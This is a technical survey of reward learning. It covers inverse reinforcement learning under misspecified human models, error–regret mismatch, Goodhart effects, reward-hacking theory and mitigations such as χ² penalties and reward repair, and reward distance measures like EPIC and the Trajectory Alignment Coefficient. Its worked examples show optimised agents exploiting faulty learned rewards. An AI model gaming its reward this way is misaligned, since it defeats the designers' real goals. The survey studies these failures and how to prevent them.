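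A restriction also explains why Hong and colleagues were more optimistic. They proved that the average squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence between the assumed policy and the real one, where c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. This condition requires the likelihood of each action to curve downwards by at least a certain amount as the reward parameters move in any direction. It fails whenever the learner allows arbitrary shaping, because shaping doesn't change the likelihood. The condition therefore excludes the ambiguity that causes the problem in Skalse and Abate's theorems.

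Their bound on the divergence can also be very loose. For an MCE person in the two-state example with β = 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.901, the bound is 0.40, while the actual divergence is less than one ten-millionth.

In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the learner had to infer only one number, which was the reward for reaching a goal in three grid worlds and the position of the landing pad in the game Lunar Lander. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or misjudged the dynamics, and also collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as its model of the demonstrators came closer to a policy that imitated these people. This is good evidence that moderate errors are tolerable when the form of the reward is known,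 but with only one unknown number, the learner could not have inferred a reward with harmful shaping.

A prior can replace a strict limit. Suppose a set of reward functions contains the true one with 95% probability, and the learner chooses from that set whenever a function in it fits. If the model is ε-robust on the set, the error is at most ε with at least 95% probability.

Another approach is to average over the reward functions that fit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes priors for which this average has an explicit formula. In the discount example, a prior that gives equal weight to Φ and −Φ would cancel the potentials, leaving the harmless function in the first row. But if the choice is between R† and −R†, the average is zero everywhere. This zero function is at distance 0.5 from both, so averaging avoids a total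 reversal, but the user can't use the result to determine which policies are better.

### People who change their minds

The discount example still assumes that the person discounts exponentially. Evidence from psychology suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

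A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, and a resolute person sticks to the original plan. A learner that assumes exponential discounting and optimal behaviour can fit the naive person's behaviour only by inferring that paying for a membership is at least as good as not paying, when the true value of paying is −1.

A learner with the right model of the person may still be unable to tell from behaviour which reward function is correct. In nearly every environment where episodes have a maximum length, some pairs of reward functions produce the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This result excludes the case where both kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the error is when the learner assumes the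 wrong kind of discounting.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared several simulated biases and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one grid world, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is out of view. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other one. It wouldn't infer this if its model of the person included the four-step limit.

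Learners can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot takes the person's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of their true reward. Other mistakes about the options do less harm, so the paper suggests that unsure designers err towards those.

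### Allowing for mistakes

If a model assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, one mistake by the demonstrator can rule out the true reward function. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) replaces this strict test with a graded one. It scores each reward function by how much less return the demonstrator's policy gets under it than the best policy would. Suppose someone chooses a muffin over cake and soup. A reward function that gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup scores only 0.01, while one that gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the other two scores 1. If the demonstrator never loses more than U under their true reward function, keeping every function that scores at most U is guaranteed to keep the true one.

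The score measures how well a reward function fits the behaviour, so it can't show how close the function is to the true one. A function that still gives the muffin 0.99 but gives the soup 1 and the cake 0 also scores 0.01, though it reverses the ranking of cake and soup. The score also depends on scale. Dividing the worst of these three functions by 100 lowers its score from 1 to 0.01 without changing the ranking.

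Villin and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for experts who differ slightly from the MCE model. They assume that a single reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual error from limited data. If only the temperature is wrong, the expert's loss grows with the square of the mismatch. Villin and colleagues' assumption resembles Skalse and Abate's condition for ε-robustness, but it must hold across environments. A wrong discount factor may violate it, because the reward function that compensates for the error can change from one environment to the next.

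More data doesn't correct a wrong model of human behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in the assumed decision rule from errors in estimating the policy and its values, and its error bounds cover the estimation errors. If the decision rule is wrong, the method still estimates a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's.

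Learning the behavioural model along with the reward function is difficult because someone who wants a thing and always chooses well behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. As Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest combination of behavioural model and reward function doesn't rule out such degenerate answers.

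Learners can sometimes estimate part of the model if they hold the rest fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns when the learner has to infer the discount factor, the rewards and the dynamics from a policy. Its formula gives 11 unknowns for the two-state example, but the policy supplies only two numbers. Economists usually assume a value for the discount factor. They can instead estimate it if they restrict the possible rewards and assume that people's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, or if they observe people with different planning horizons.

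## Does low error on the training data make a reward safe to optimise?

A learned reward function that fits its training data almost perfectly can still be dangerous to optimise, even if the model of human behaviour is right, because the optimised policy may favour transitions that are rare in the data. A low average error limits regret only if the data include every possible transition often enough for a large error to show up in the average.

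### One rare mistake

In the two-state example, the true reward is 1 for staying in Y and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the training data come from a policy that mostly heads for Y and stays there. About 85% of the transitions are stays in Y, 9% are moves from X to Y, 5% are moves back, and 1% are stays in X. The learned reward function matches the true reward except that it gives 2 for staying in X, so it is right on 99% of the data and its average error is 0.02.

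An agent that optimises this function goes to X and never leaves. Staying there forever is worth 20 under the learned reward, while going to Y is worth 9. The agent's true return is 0 and the best policy's is 9.5, so the regret is 9.5, the largest possible. If one transition in a million were a stay in X, the average error would be 0.000002 and the agent would behave the same way.

A STARC distance based on minimal forms doesn't depend on the data, and it puts these two reward functions about 0.64 apart, on a scale where unrelated functions are 0.71 apart. A distance that depends on sampled transitions can miss a rare mistake, as EPIC did with Mirage.

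Low error does give a guarantee if we know how thinly the data cover the environment. Let ε be the average absolute error, and let p be the share of the data taken up by the rarest possible combination of state and action. No single error can be larger than ε/p, because it would push the average above ε by itself. By the same argument as in the proof of EPIC's bound, the regret from optimising the learned reward is at most

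2ε / (p(1 − γ)).

In the example, p is 0.01, so the bound is 2,000 times ε. When ε is 0.02, the bound is 40, which is more than any policy could lose. An ε of 0.0005 would guarantee a regret of at most 1.

For any given data distribution that covers every move, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions still allow high regret. Fluri et al. call the second situation an error–regret mismatch, and they prove general versions of both results in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For language models, p is too small for the guarantee to be useful. A ten-word reply from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁴⁰ forms, and no dataset covers them all.

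Some of the average error may also be harmless. If a reward model scores every response to one prompt 5 points too high, its error is large, but the best response still gets the highest score. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting scores directly with fitting the differences between scores for the same prompt. Taking differences cancels such shifts. The paper tests both methods on responses from a small language model, with each of three existing reward models supplying the true scores. With 512 scored responses per prompt, fitting differences lowered regret by 10% to 24%. Fitting scores directly can work better when the scores contain no such shifts and the responses to each prompt are much alike. For both methods, the paper derives a bound on regret from a bound on prediction error only by assuming that the data cover the responses that matter.

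### The effect of more optimisation

Best-of-n sampling shows how harder optimisation exposes a rare mistake. A language model writes n responses, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Suppose 1% of responses contain a flaw that earns the top score. The reward model's average error is the same for every n, but the system returns a flawed response 1% of the time when n is 1, 10% when n is 10, 63% when n is 100 and over 99% when n is 500.

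*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a general result of this kind, that the regret of best-of-n can grow roughly in proportion to ε√n, where ε is the root-mean-square error. If the reward model overrates the flawed responses by 1, ε is 0.1, and ε√n reaches 1 when n is 100. The reward model scores the chosen response above an ordinary one with probability n/(n + 1), so the system appears to improve as n grows.

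More optimisation doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four patterns that earlier work identified for methods like best-of-n: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, and decline then improvement.

The effect of selecting harder for high scores depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results for the case where a score is the true value plus an error. If very large errors are much rarer than very large true values, the top scores mostly reflect true value, and harder selection keeps helping. As large errors become more common, harder selection stops helping and eventually makes the results worse.

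Whether a reward is safe to optimise also depends on the agent's abilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its reward function contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. It also proves that, however little information is available, some reward function leads to better results than today's if the agent's abilities are limited enough. The second result doesn't specify how limited they must be.

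### Why true return rises and then falls

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this using the picture of policies as points in a flat-sided shape and reward functions as arrows. In the two-state example, the angle between the true reward and the faulty learned one is about 80°.

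Suppose the agent starts by acting at random and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the learned return fastest.

| Stage | Policy | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Random | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Reaches an edge of the shape | Never leaves X, leaves Y about 5% of the time | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| End | Goes to X and stays there | 19 | 0 |

At first, the agent can move straight along the learned arrow. This also raises the true return, because the angle between the learned and true arrows is less than 90°. The agent reaches an edge when its probability of leaving X falls to zero. It can then increase the learned return only by moving along the edge, which means leaving Y more often and lowers the true return.

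Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to work out when to stop training. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, and let φ be the angle between the learned arrow and the direction in which the policy is moving. The true return cannot fall while φ + θ is less than 90°, so training stops once the sum exceeds 90°. This happens when the learned return gained per unit of distance through the shape drops below sin θ times the length of the learned arrow.

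In the example, φ is 0° until the agent reaches the edge and 69° after that. With θ at 80°, the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is 3.3, which is better than 0 but far below the best policy's 9.5. A designer who wrongly believed that θ was at most 20° would let training continue and end up with a true return of 0.

The team tested the idea in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random MDPs. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and trained agents on ten mixtures of the two with varying amounts of optimisation. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the reward functions, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens in real tasks.

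The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as the reward would begin to fall under any reward function within the angle θ, even if the true reward would still rise. It gave up less reward when θ was small.

### Reward functions that can never mislead

A designer might prefer a learned reward that is safe however far the optimisation goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

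J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable pair may still differ, because one function can rank two policies as equal when the other doesn't.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward function that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. If the function also ignores the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though those two are worth more together.

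Even the first function fails if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both the learned reward and the true one. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the learned reward and 1 under the true one, so the two rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly always the case. If a set of policies contains a solid region, however small, two reward functions are unhackable on it only if they rank all its policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because, if the two arrows point in different directions, some direction makes an acute angle with one and an obtuse angle with the other. A small step in that direction raises one return and lowers the other, and any solid region has room for such a step. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic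 policies doesn't help, because both sets contain solid regions.

Interesting unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight combinations of rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fills a small gap in the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. For instance, the occupancy measures of just two policies always lie on one line, so two reward functions that each prefer one of the policies must either agree completely or contradict each other.

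Unhackability is too strict to be a practical test because it counts every disagreement, including disagreements about policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, but the existence of such a policy could make its reward function hackable. They stress that a hackable reward function won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. They advise restricting the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

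### Staying close to a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation r on the actions that a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, takes. They say that reward hacking occurs if optimising the learned reward gives a lower true return than the reference policy does.

They prove a lower limit on the improvement over the reference policy:

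(J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [(J′(π) − J′(π₀)) / σ′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

π₀ is the reference policy, J and J′ are the true and learned returns multiplied by 1 − γ, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the two rewards on the reference policy's moves. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far π has moved from the reference policy. For each move, divide its probability under π by its probability under π₀. χ² is the average of this ratio over the moves that π makes, minus 1. If π makes any move that the reference policy never makes, the bound doesn't apply.

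In the two-state example, suppose the reference policy is the one that supplied the data. Its true return is 8.46, and r is about 0.85. For the policy that goes to X and stays there, χ² is about 89, and the bound allows a loss of up to 9.1, compared with an actual loss of 8.46. For the policy that goes to Y and stays there, χ² is 0.09, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.29, compared with an actual gain of 1.04. An agent that maximises the bound instead of the learned reward will therefore avoid settling in X, and the policy it chooses will gain at least 0.29.

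Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which can be too slow. Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. The reference policy gives one particular bad answer, worth 0, one time in a million. The reward model scores this answer 3 and every other answer correctly, so its average error is 0.000003. If the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy gives the bad answer over 99% of the time, because the penalty for always giving it is only about 1.4. The χ² penalty from the bound would be about 3, which is more than the 2.5 the policy gains in learned reward.

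In tasks with many steps, what the penalty compares also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a simulated patient's insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures detects this change. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a lower bound on the true improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

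They compared the penalties on five tasks in which optimising the learned or handwritten reward alone leads to bad results. The table shows median true returns over five runs (higher is better). In the language-model task, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
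| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in every task, but the improvement over the reference policy varied widely. In the pandemic task, it closed only about a ninth of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the language-model task, its lead over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs of the KL method. The researchers also chose the weight for each penalty that gave the highest true return, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this.

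Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid using the true reward in this way. They train the agent against the worst reward function that has an assumed correlation with the learned one, and pick the correlation that gives the best worst-case return. Their bound is slightly tighter. In the two-state example, it puts the loss of the policy that settles in X at no more than 8.46, almost exactly its actual loss. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation.

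They also found that the earlier method undertrained the neural network that estimates how far the agent has departed from the reference policy. Agents could therefore still make moves that the reference policy never makes, and for those moves the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward might be. Training the network for longer greatly reduced the number of these moves.

### Correcting the reward function

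Another option is to fix the reward's faults after the agent finds them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to a human-written reward function. In each round, an agent trains on the corrected reward, and a person compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy.

In the two-state example, the first round would compare an agent sitting in X with one that spends most of its time in Y. The person prefers the second, and the correction could fit that preference by raising the reward for staying in Y or lowering the reward for staying in X. The method favours lowering the reward for the worse trajectory, on the theory that handwritten rewards usually go wrong by being too high. It also discourages changes where the original reward already matches the person's preferences. Both biases weaken over the rounds, so the data can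 override them.

In tests on the first four tasks in the table, with artificial preferences generated from the true reward, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward function from scratch. After two corrections, it was clearly ahead on every task except traffic control. It still performed well when the reference policy was random, because the reference only has to provide a useful contrast.

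The paper proves that regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, but the proof is for a version that explores more deliberately than the one tested, and it assumes that a trajectory's return is linear in known features. For the tested version, the paper proves that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This assumes error-free judgements about every pair of trajectories that the two policies can produce. The corrected reward is then unhackable for those two policies, but it may still be wrong about others, which may be why longer training worsened performance on the glucose task.

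### What has to be known about the true reward

All of these guarantees depend on some information about the true reward.

| Guarantee | Information needed about the true reward | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error with full coverage | Its values on a sample of the data | Any policy |
| Angle-based stopping | An upper limit on its angle to the learned reward | Policies along one training path |
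| Unhackability | How it ranks every pair of policies in the set | Any policy in the set |
| Correlation with a χ² penalty | Its correlation with the learned reward on the reference policy's moves | Policies that make only moves the reference policy sometimes makes |
| Corrected reward | Comparisons between trajectories | The final policy, compared with the reference policy |

To estimate the correlation, a researcher only has to run the reference policy and ask an expert to score a sample of its moves, but a small sample may contain none of the moves that the learned reward gets wrong. In the two-state example, a random sample of 100 transitions has a 37% chance of including no stays in X. The two rewards would then agree perfectly on the sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the χ² penalty would be zero. The agent would go to X and stay there. If only one transition in a million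 were a stay in X, even a sample of 100,000 would include none nine times out of ten.

To estimate the angle, the researcher also needs true rewards for moves that the reference policy rarely makes. Collecting them takes more work, and nobody could score every move in a large environment. In the two-state example, though, one expert score for staying in X would reveal the mistake.

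## How have reward distances been used to judge learned rewards?

Researchers in control and robotics have mostly used reward distances in simulations, where they could compare a learned reward with the true reward or something close to it. The distances have helped them choose among behaviours a robot had already learned and check whether a reward model was improving, but have been much less useful for deciding when a reward is good enough to train on. Where no true reward exists, the most practical replacement so far is a person's ranking of trajectories.

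### Choosing among learned skills

A robot can learn a range of skills before anyone gives it a task. In one approach, each skill has its own code z, a short list of numbers. One network chooses actions suited to the code, and another, the discriminator, scores how well each transition matches it. The robot trains on these scores as rewards, so every z comes with both a reward function and a policy trained on it. When a task arrives, the usual way to find the most suitable skill is to try many of them.

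Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, instead compare reward functions, looking for the z whose discriminator reward has the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward. They draw states at random from within the workspace's known bounds and use 1,024 samples to compute the canonical forms. They search for z without having to move the robot, using random sampling, gradient descent or the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples new candidates near the best ones so far.

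The table shows the average return of the chosen skill on two simulated robot-arm tasks, before any further training.

| How the skill was chosen | Reaching a target | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, cross-entropy method | 95.9 | 80.2 |
| EPIC, random sampling | 92.5 | 77.6 |
| EPIC, gradient descent | 87.5 | 73.1 |
| Trying out ten evenly spaced skills | 97.3 | 72.1 |
| Trying out skills, cross-entropy method | 87.8 | 75.4 |
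| Trying out ten random skills | 85.0 | 74.3 |
| One random skill | 16.7 | 51.5 |

EPIC's main benefit is that it finds skills about as good as those found by trial-based methods, without running trials. On four kitchen tasks, it matched the best trial-based method on three and did worse on the fourth, 187 to 208. On six longer tasks that needed a sequence of skills, the best of three EPIC searches beat trials on four, but choosing the best search afterwards biases the comparison in EPIC's favor.

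Replacing EPIC with the L1 distance cut the return from 21.0 to 8.7, and replacing it with L2 cut it to 7.9. Adding a learned scaling factor to those two distances made the results even worse, so EPIC's advantage can't come only from ignoring scale.

The method needs the task's reward as a function it can evaluate anywhere, and Adeniji and colleagues note that this function should ideally be well shaped. A close match doesn't show that the robot has mastered the skill, because EPIC compares only the rewards. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, a 2025 paper on robot rewards, uses EPIC as an objective in training the reward model.

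### Grading rewards that come from images

CLIP is a vision-language model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, so that an image and a matching caption get similar lists. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this similarity as a reward in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. To teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, they compared each image of it with the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling". With the largest CLIP model, the humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly.

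Nobody has a true reward function for kneeling, so the team used human labels of 1 for states that show kneeling and 0 for all others. Both this reward and CLIP's depend only on the state the agent enters, so EPIC's correction is the same for every transition, and the distance reduces to the Pearson distance between the original rewards.

Across four CLIP models, the distance from the human labels fell smoothly as the models got larger. However, agents trained with the three smaller models never learned to kneel, while agents trained with the largest succeeded every time. The distance therefore ranked the best model first but did not show where the threshold for success would be.

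The labels may be part of the reason. Suppose standing, half-kneeling and kneeling are equally common in the data and are labelled 0, 0 and 1. A reward model that gives 0, 0.5 and 1 is at a distance of 0.26 from the labels. One that gives 0.5, 0 and 1 is at the same distance, but it penalises a standing robot for starting to kneel. These labels test whether a reward recognises the goal, but an agent also needs a reward that guides it there.

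*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* avoids this problem by using only tasks with a known reward function. It adapts a vision-language model using known regularities of the task, such as that a pole leaning 15 degrees left should get the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees right. The EPIC distance fell from 0.43 to 0.28 in a pole-balancing task and from 0.31 to 0.23 in a hill-climbing task. The gains were smaller for a robot arm (0.34 to 0.31) and a robot hand turning a cube (0.30 to 0.26). Policies also learned faster on the adapted rewards. However, the model had already been trained on the true reward until it could partly solve each task, so the results don't show that the method would improve a poor reward model.

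### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

EPIC and its relatives need a second reward function. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace it with a person who ranks trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a form of Kendall's tau, so it runs from −1 to 1:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

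In their example, a car's reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person ranks these three outcomes and a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

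If the gamble were left out, the coefficient would be 1, even though an agent trained on this reward would accept a 10% risk of crashing. Ranking only single trajectories can't reveal that the penalty for a crash is too small. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a trivial disagreement could also produce a score of 0.67.

Positive scaling never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is also guaranteed to leave it unchanged if and only if the two items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The proof assumes trajectories that never end. If a clip stops partway, the potential of its last state also affects the return, and shaping can change the ranking. Next-state redistribution can also change the ranking. For example, the two outcomes of a coin flip tie if each earns a reward of 1, but not if one earns 2 and the other 0.

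Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tried the coefficient on a grid world task in which an agent has to keep eating but can't eat while thirsty. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Their average workload rating also fell with the coefficient, from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's performance measure, so it contained none of the errors a person might make.

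A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from the game Lunar Lander and chose the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to fit these choices. Agents trained on the adjusted reward functions reached the landing pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With only five or six people in each group, both figures have standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points.

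Practitioners in both groups changed the weights more than 40 times on average, so the team also developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise. It replaces each agreement or disagreement with tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the preferred and rejected trajectories and α sets how sharply the function switches from −1 to 1. In three control tasks, rewards trained this way performed at least as well as those trained with the usual Bradley–Terry method. However, a high coefficient on the pairs used for training is not independent evidence that the reward is good.

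The coefficient can also compare two reward functions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) applied it to trajectories seen during training on three simulated tasks. Its new method came closest to the true ranking for a walking robot (0.72) and a standing humanoid (0.63), but an older method did better for a running robot (0.88, compared with 0.60 for the new method).

### Rewards written by language models

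Training an agent takes much longer than checking a reward function against stored trajectories, so some systems use a ranking check to discard bad candidates before training. CARD, for example, has a language model write reward code and then checks whether the code scores earlier successes above earlier failures. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training. In tests reported in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD used about a tenth as much training as the methods it was compared with and did somewhat worse, but those tests don't isolate the effect of the check.

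*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in the same way for a racing game. A language model writes a batch of reward functions, and the system trains agents only on those that best fit preferences from earlier rounds. A vision-language model provides these preferences by comparing the trained agents. The filter can't help in the first round, when there are no preferences yet. If the vision-language model misjudges some kind of driving, the filter will favour rewards with the same fault.

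Distance from a benchmark's own reward has been little help in choosing among written rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View* found only weak correlations, but on its four locomotion and reaching tasks, EPIC did separate the written rewards (distances of 0.3 to 0.45) from random ones (0.74).

### Making a reward function readable

A designer can't tell from a distance of 0.3 what is wrong with a learned reward. Looking at the reward function might help, but shaping can make a simple function confusing to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the shaping potential that makes the function as simple as possible, then plot the result. They measure simplicity either by the average size of the rewards, which favours functions with many zeros, or by how much the reward changes from one step to the next.

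In the two-state example, the absolute values of the shaped rewards (0, 9, 0 and −10) add up to 19. Further shaping can lower this total to a minimum of 1, which only the original reward function (1 for staying in Y) achieves.

In 10-by-10 grid worlds, the method recovered rewards close to the originals from heavily shaped versions. It worked less well on learned rewards, which stayed noisy. Jenner and Gleave argue that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors, since shaping can't remove it and the same method produced clean plots from shaped versions of the true reward. They judged the plots themselves and did not test whether other people could use them to find faults.

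### A practical procedure

When a true reward is available, the first decision is which differences to ignore. This depends on how the learned reward will be used.

| Situation | Differences to ignore | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| One known environment, with accurate value estimates | Scaling, shaping, redistribution | STARC |
| The dynamics may change | Scaling, shaping | EPIC |
| Fixed dynamics, and the learned reward is unreliable on impossible moves | Scaling, shaping | DARD |
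| Rewards known only for recorded transitions | Scaling, shaping | SRRD |
| No true reward, but someone can rank trajectories | Scaling, and shaping if trajectories start alike | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient |

The next step is to choose the transitions. A good first choice is a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which exposed the Mirage reward. The measurement is worth repeating with several mixtures, because if the ranking of the candidate rewards changes, the choice of transitions is affecting the result as much as the rewards are.

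The tester should then measure the noise by adding a random potential to the true reward and computing the distance between the result and the original. That distance should be zero, so any other value is error. Comparing the true reward with an identical copy is a weaker test, because the same errors can appear on both sides and cancel. The potentials should be about as large as any shaping the learned reward is likely to contain, since larger ones cause more error. A large error, like STARC's on the robot arm, is a reason not to trust the learned reward's distance either. The tester should also measure a few random rewards to see what a bad score looks like in that environment.

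Finally, the tester should train new policies on the most promising rewards, with several runs for each, including some in an altered environment if the agent may have to work in one. A policy trained on the true reward for the same number of steps gives a fair standard. If a new policy has a low true return but a high learned return, the agent has found behaviour that the learned reward wrongly favours. Adding that policy's transitions to the sample and measuring the distance again should reveal the fault that the original sample missed. If both returns are low, the training probably failed.

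### When there is no true reward

Outside benchmarks, nobody can carry out most of this procedure. Even a benchmark's reward may not be what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View* examined 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's maximum reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's arm even though it once pressed hard enough to cause severe pain. A learned reward at distance zero from these benchmark rewards would have the same faults.

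Gleave and colleagues suggest using a proxy in place of the true reward. Distances measured from the proxy are accurate to within ε, the proxy's own distance from the true reward. If ε is 0.2 and two learned rewards are 0.25 and 0.40 from the proxy, the first is between 0.05 and 0.45 from the true reward and the second is between 0.20 and 0.60, so the second could still be closer to it. Establishing ε also requires true reward values from a wide enough range of transitions, so a proxy suits a benchmark, where many people can share the work, better than a single project.

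Their other suggestion is to look for clusters of agreement among functions learned by different methods. Disagreement reveals errors, because if two functions are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality means that at least one must be 0.2 or more from the true reward function. But Jenner and Gleave point out that clustering can't show whether any of the functions is correct.

Human rankings are the best of the three substitutes for most projects because they add new information about what people want, but they are imprecise. If a reward function agrees with a person on 80% of 148 independent pairs, the coefficient is 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.13. In the grid-world study, 12 trajectories gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, but that world had only 16 squares.

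People can also misjudge how well an agent has done a task. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, two raters watched videos and judged how fully each agent had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 on humanoid tasks, where success depended on things that are hard to judge by eye, such as speed. The raters mostly agreed with each other about completion (0.83) but less about whether the behaviour looked natural (0.54).

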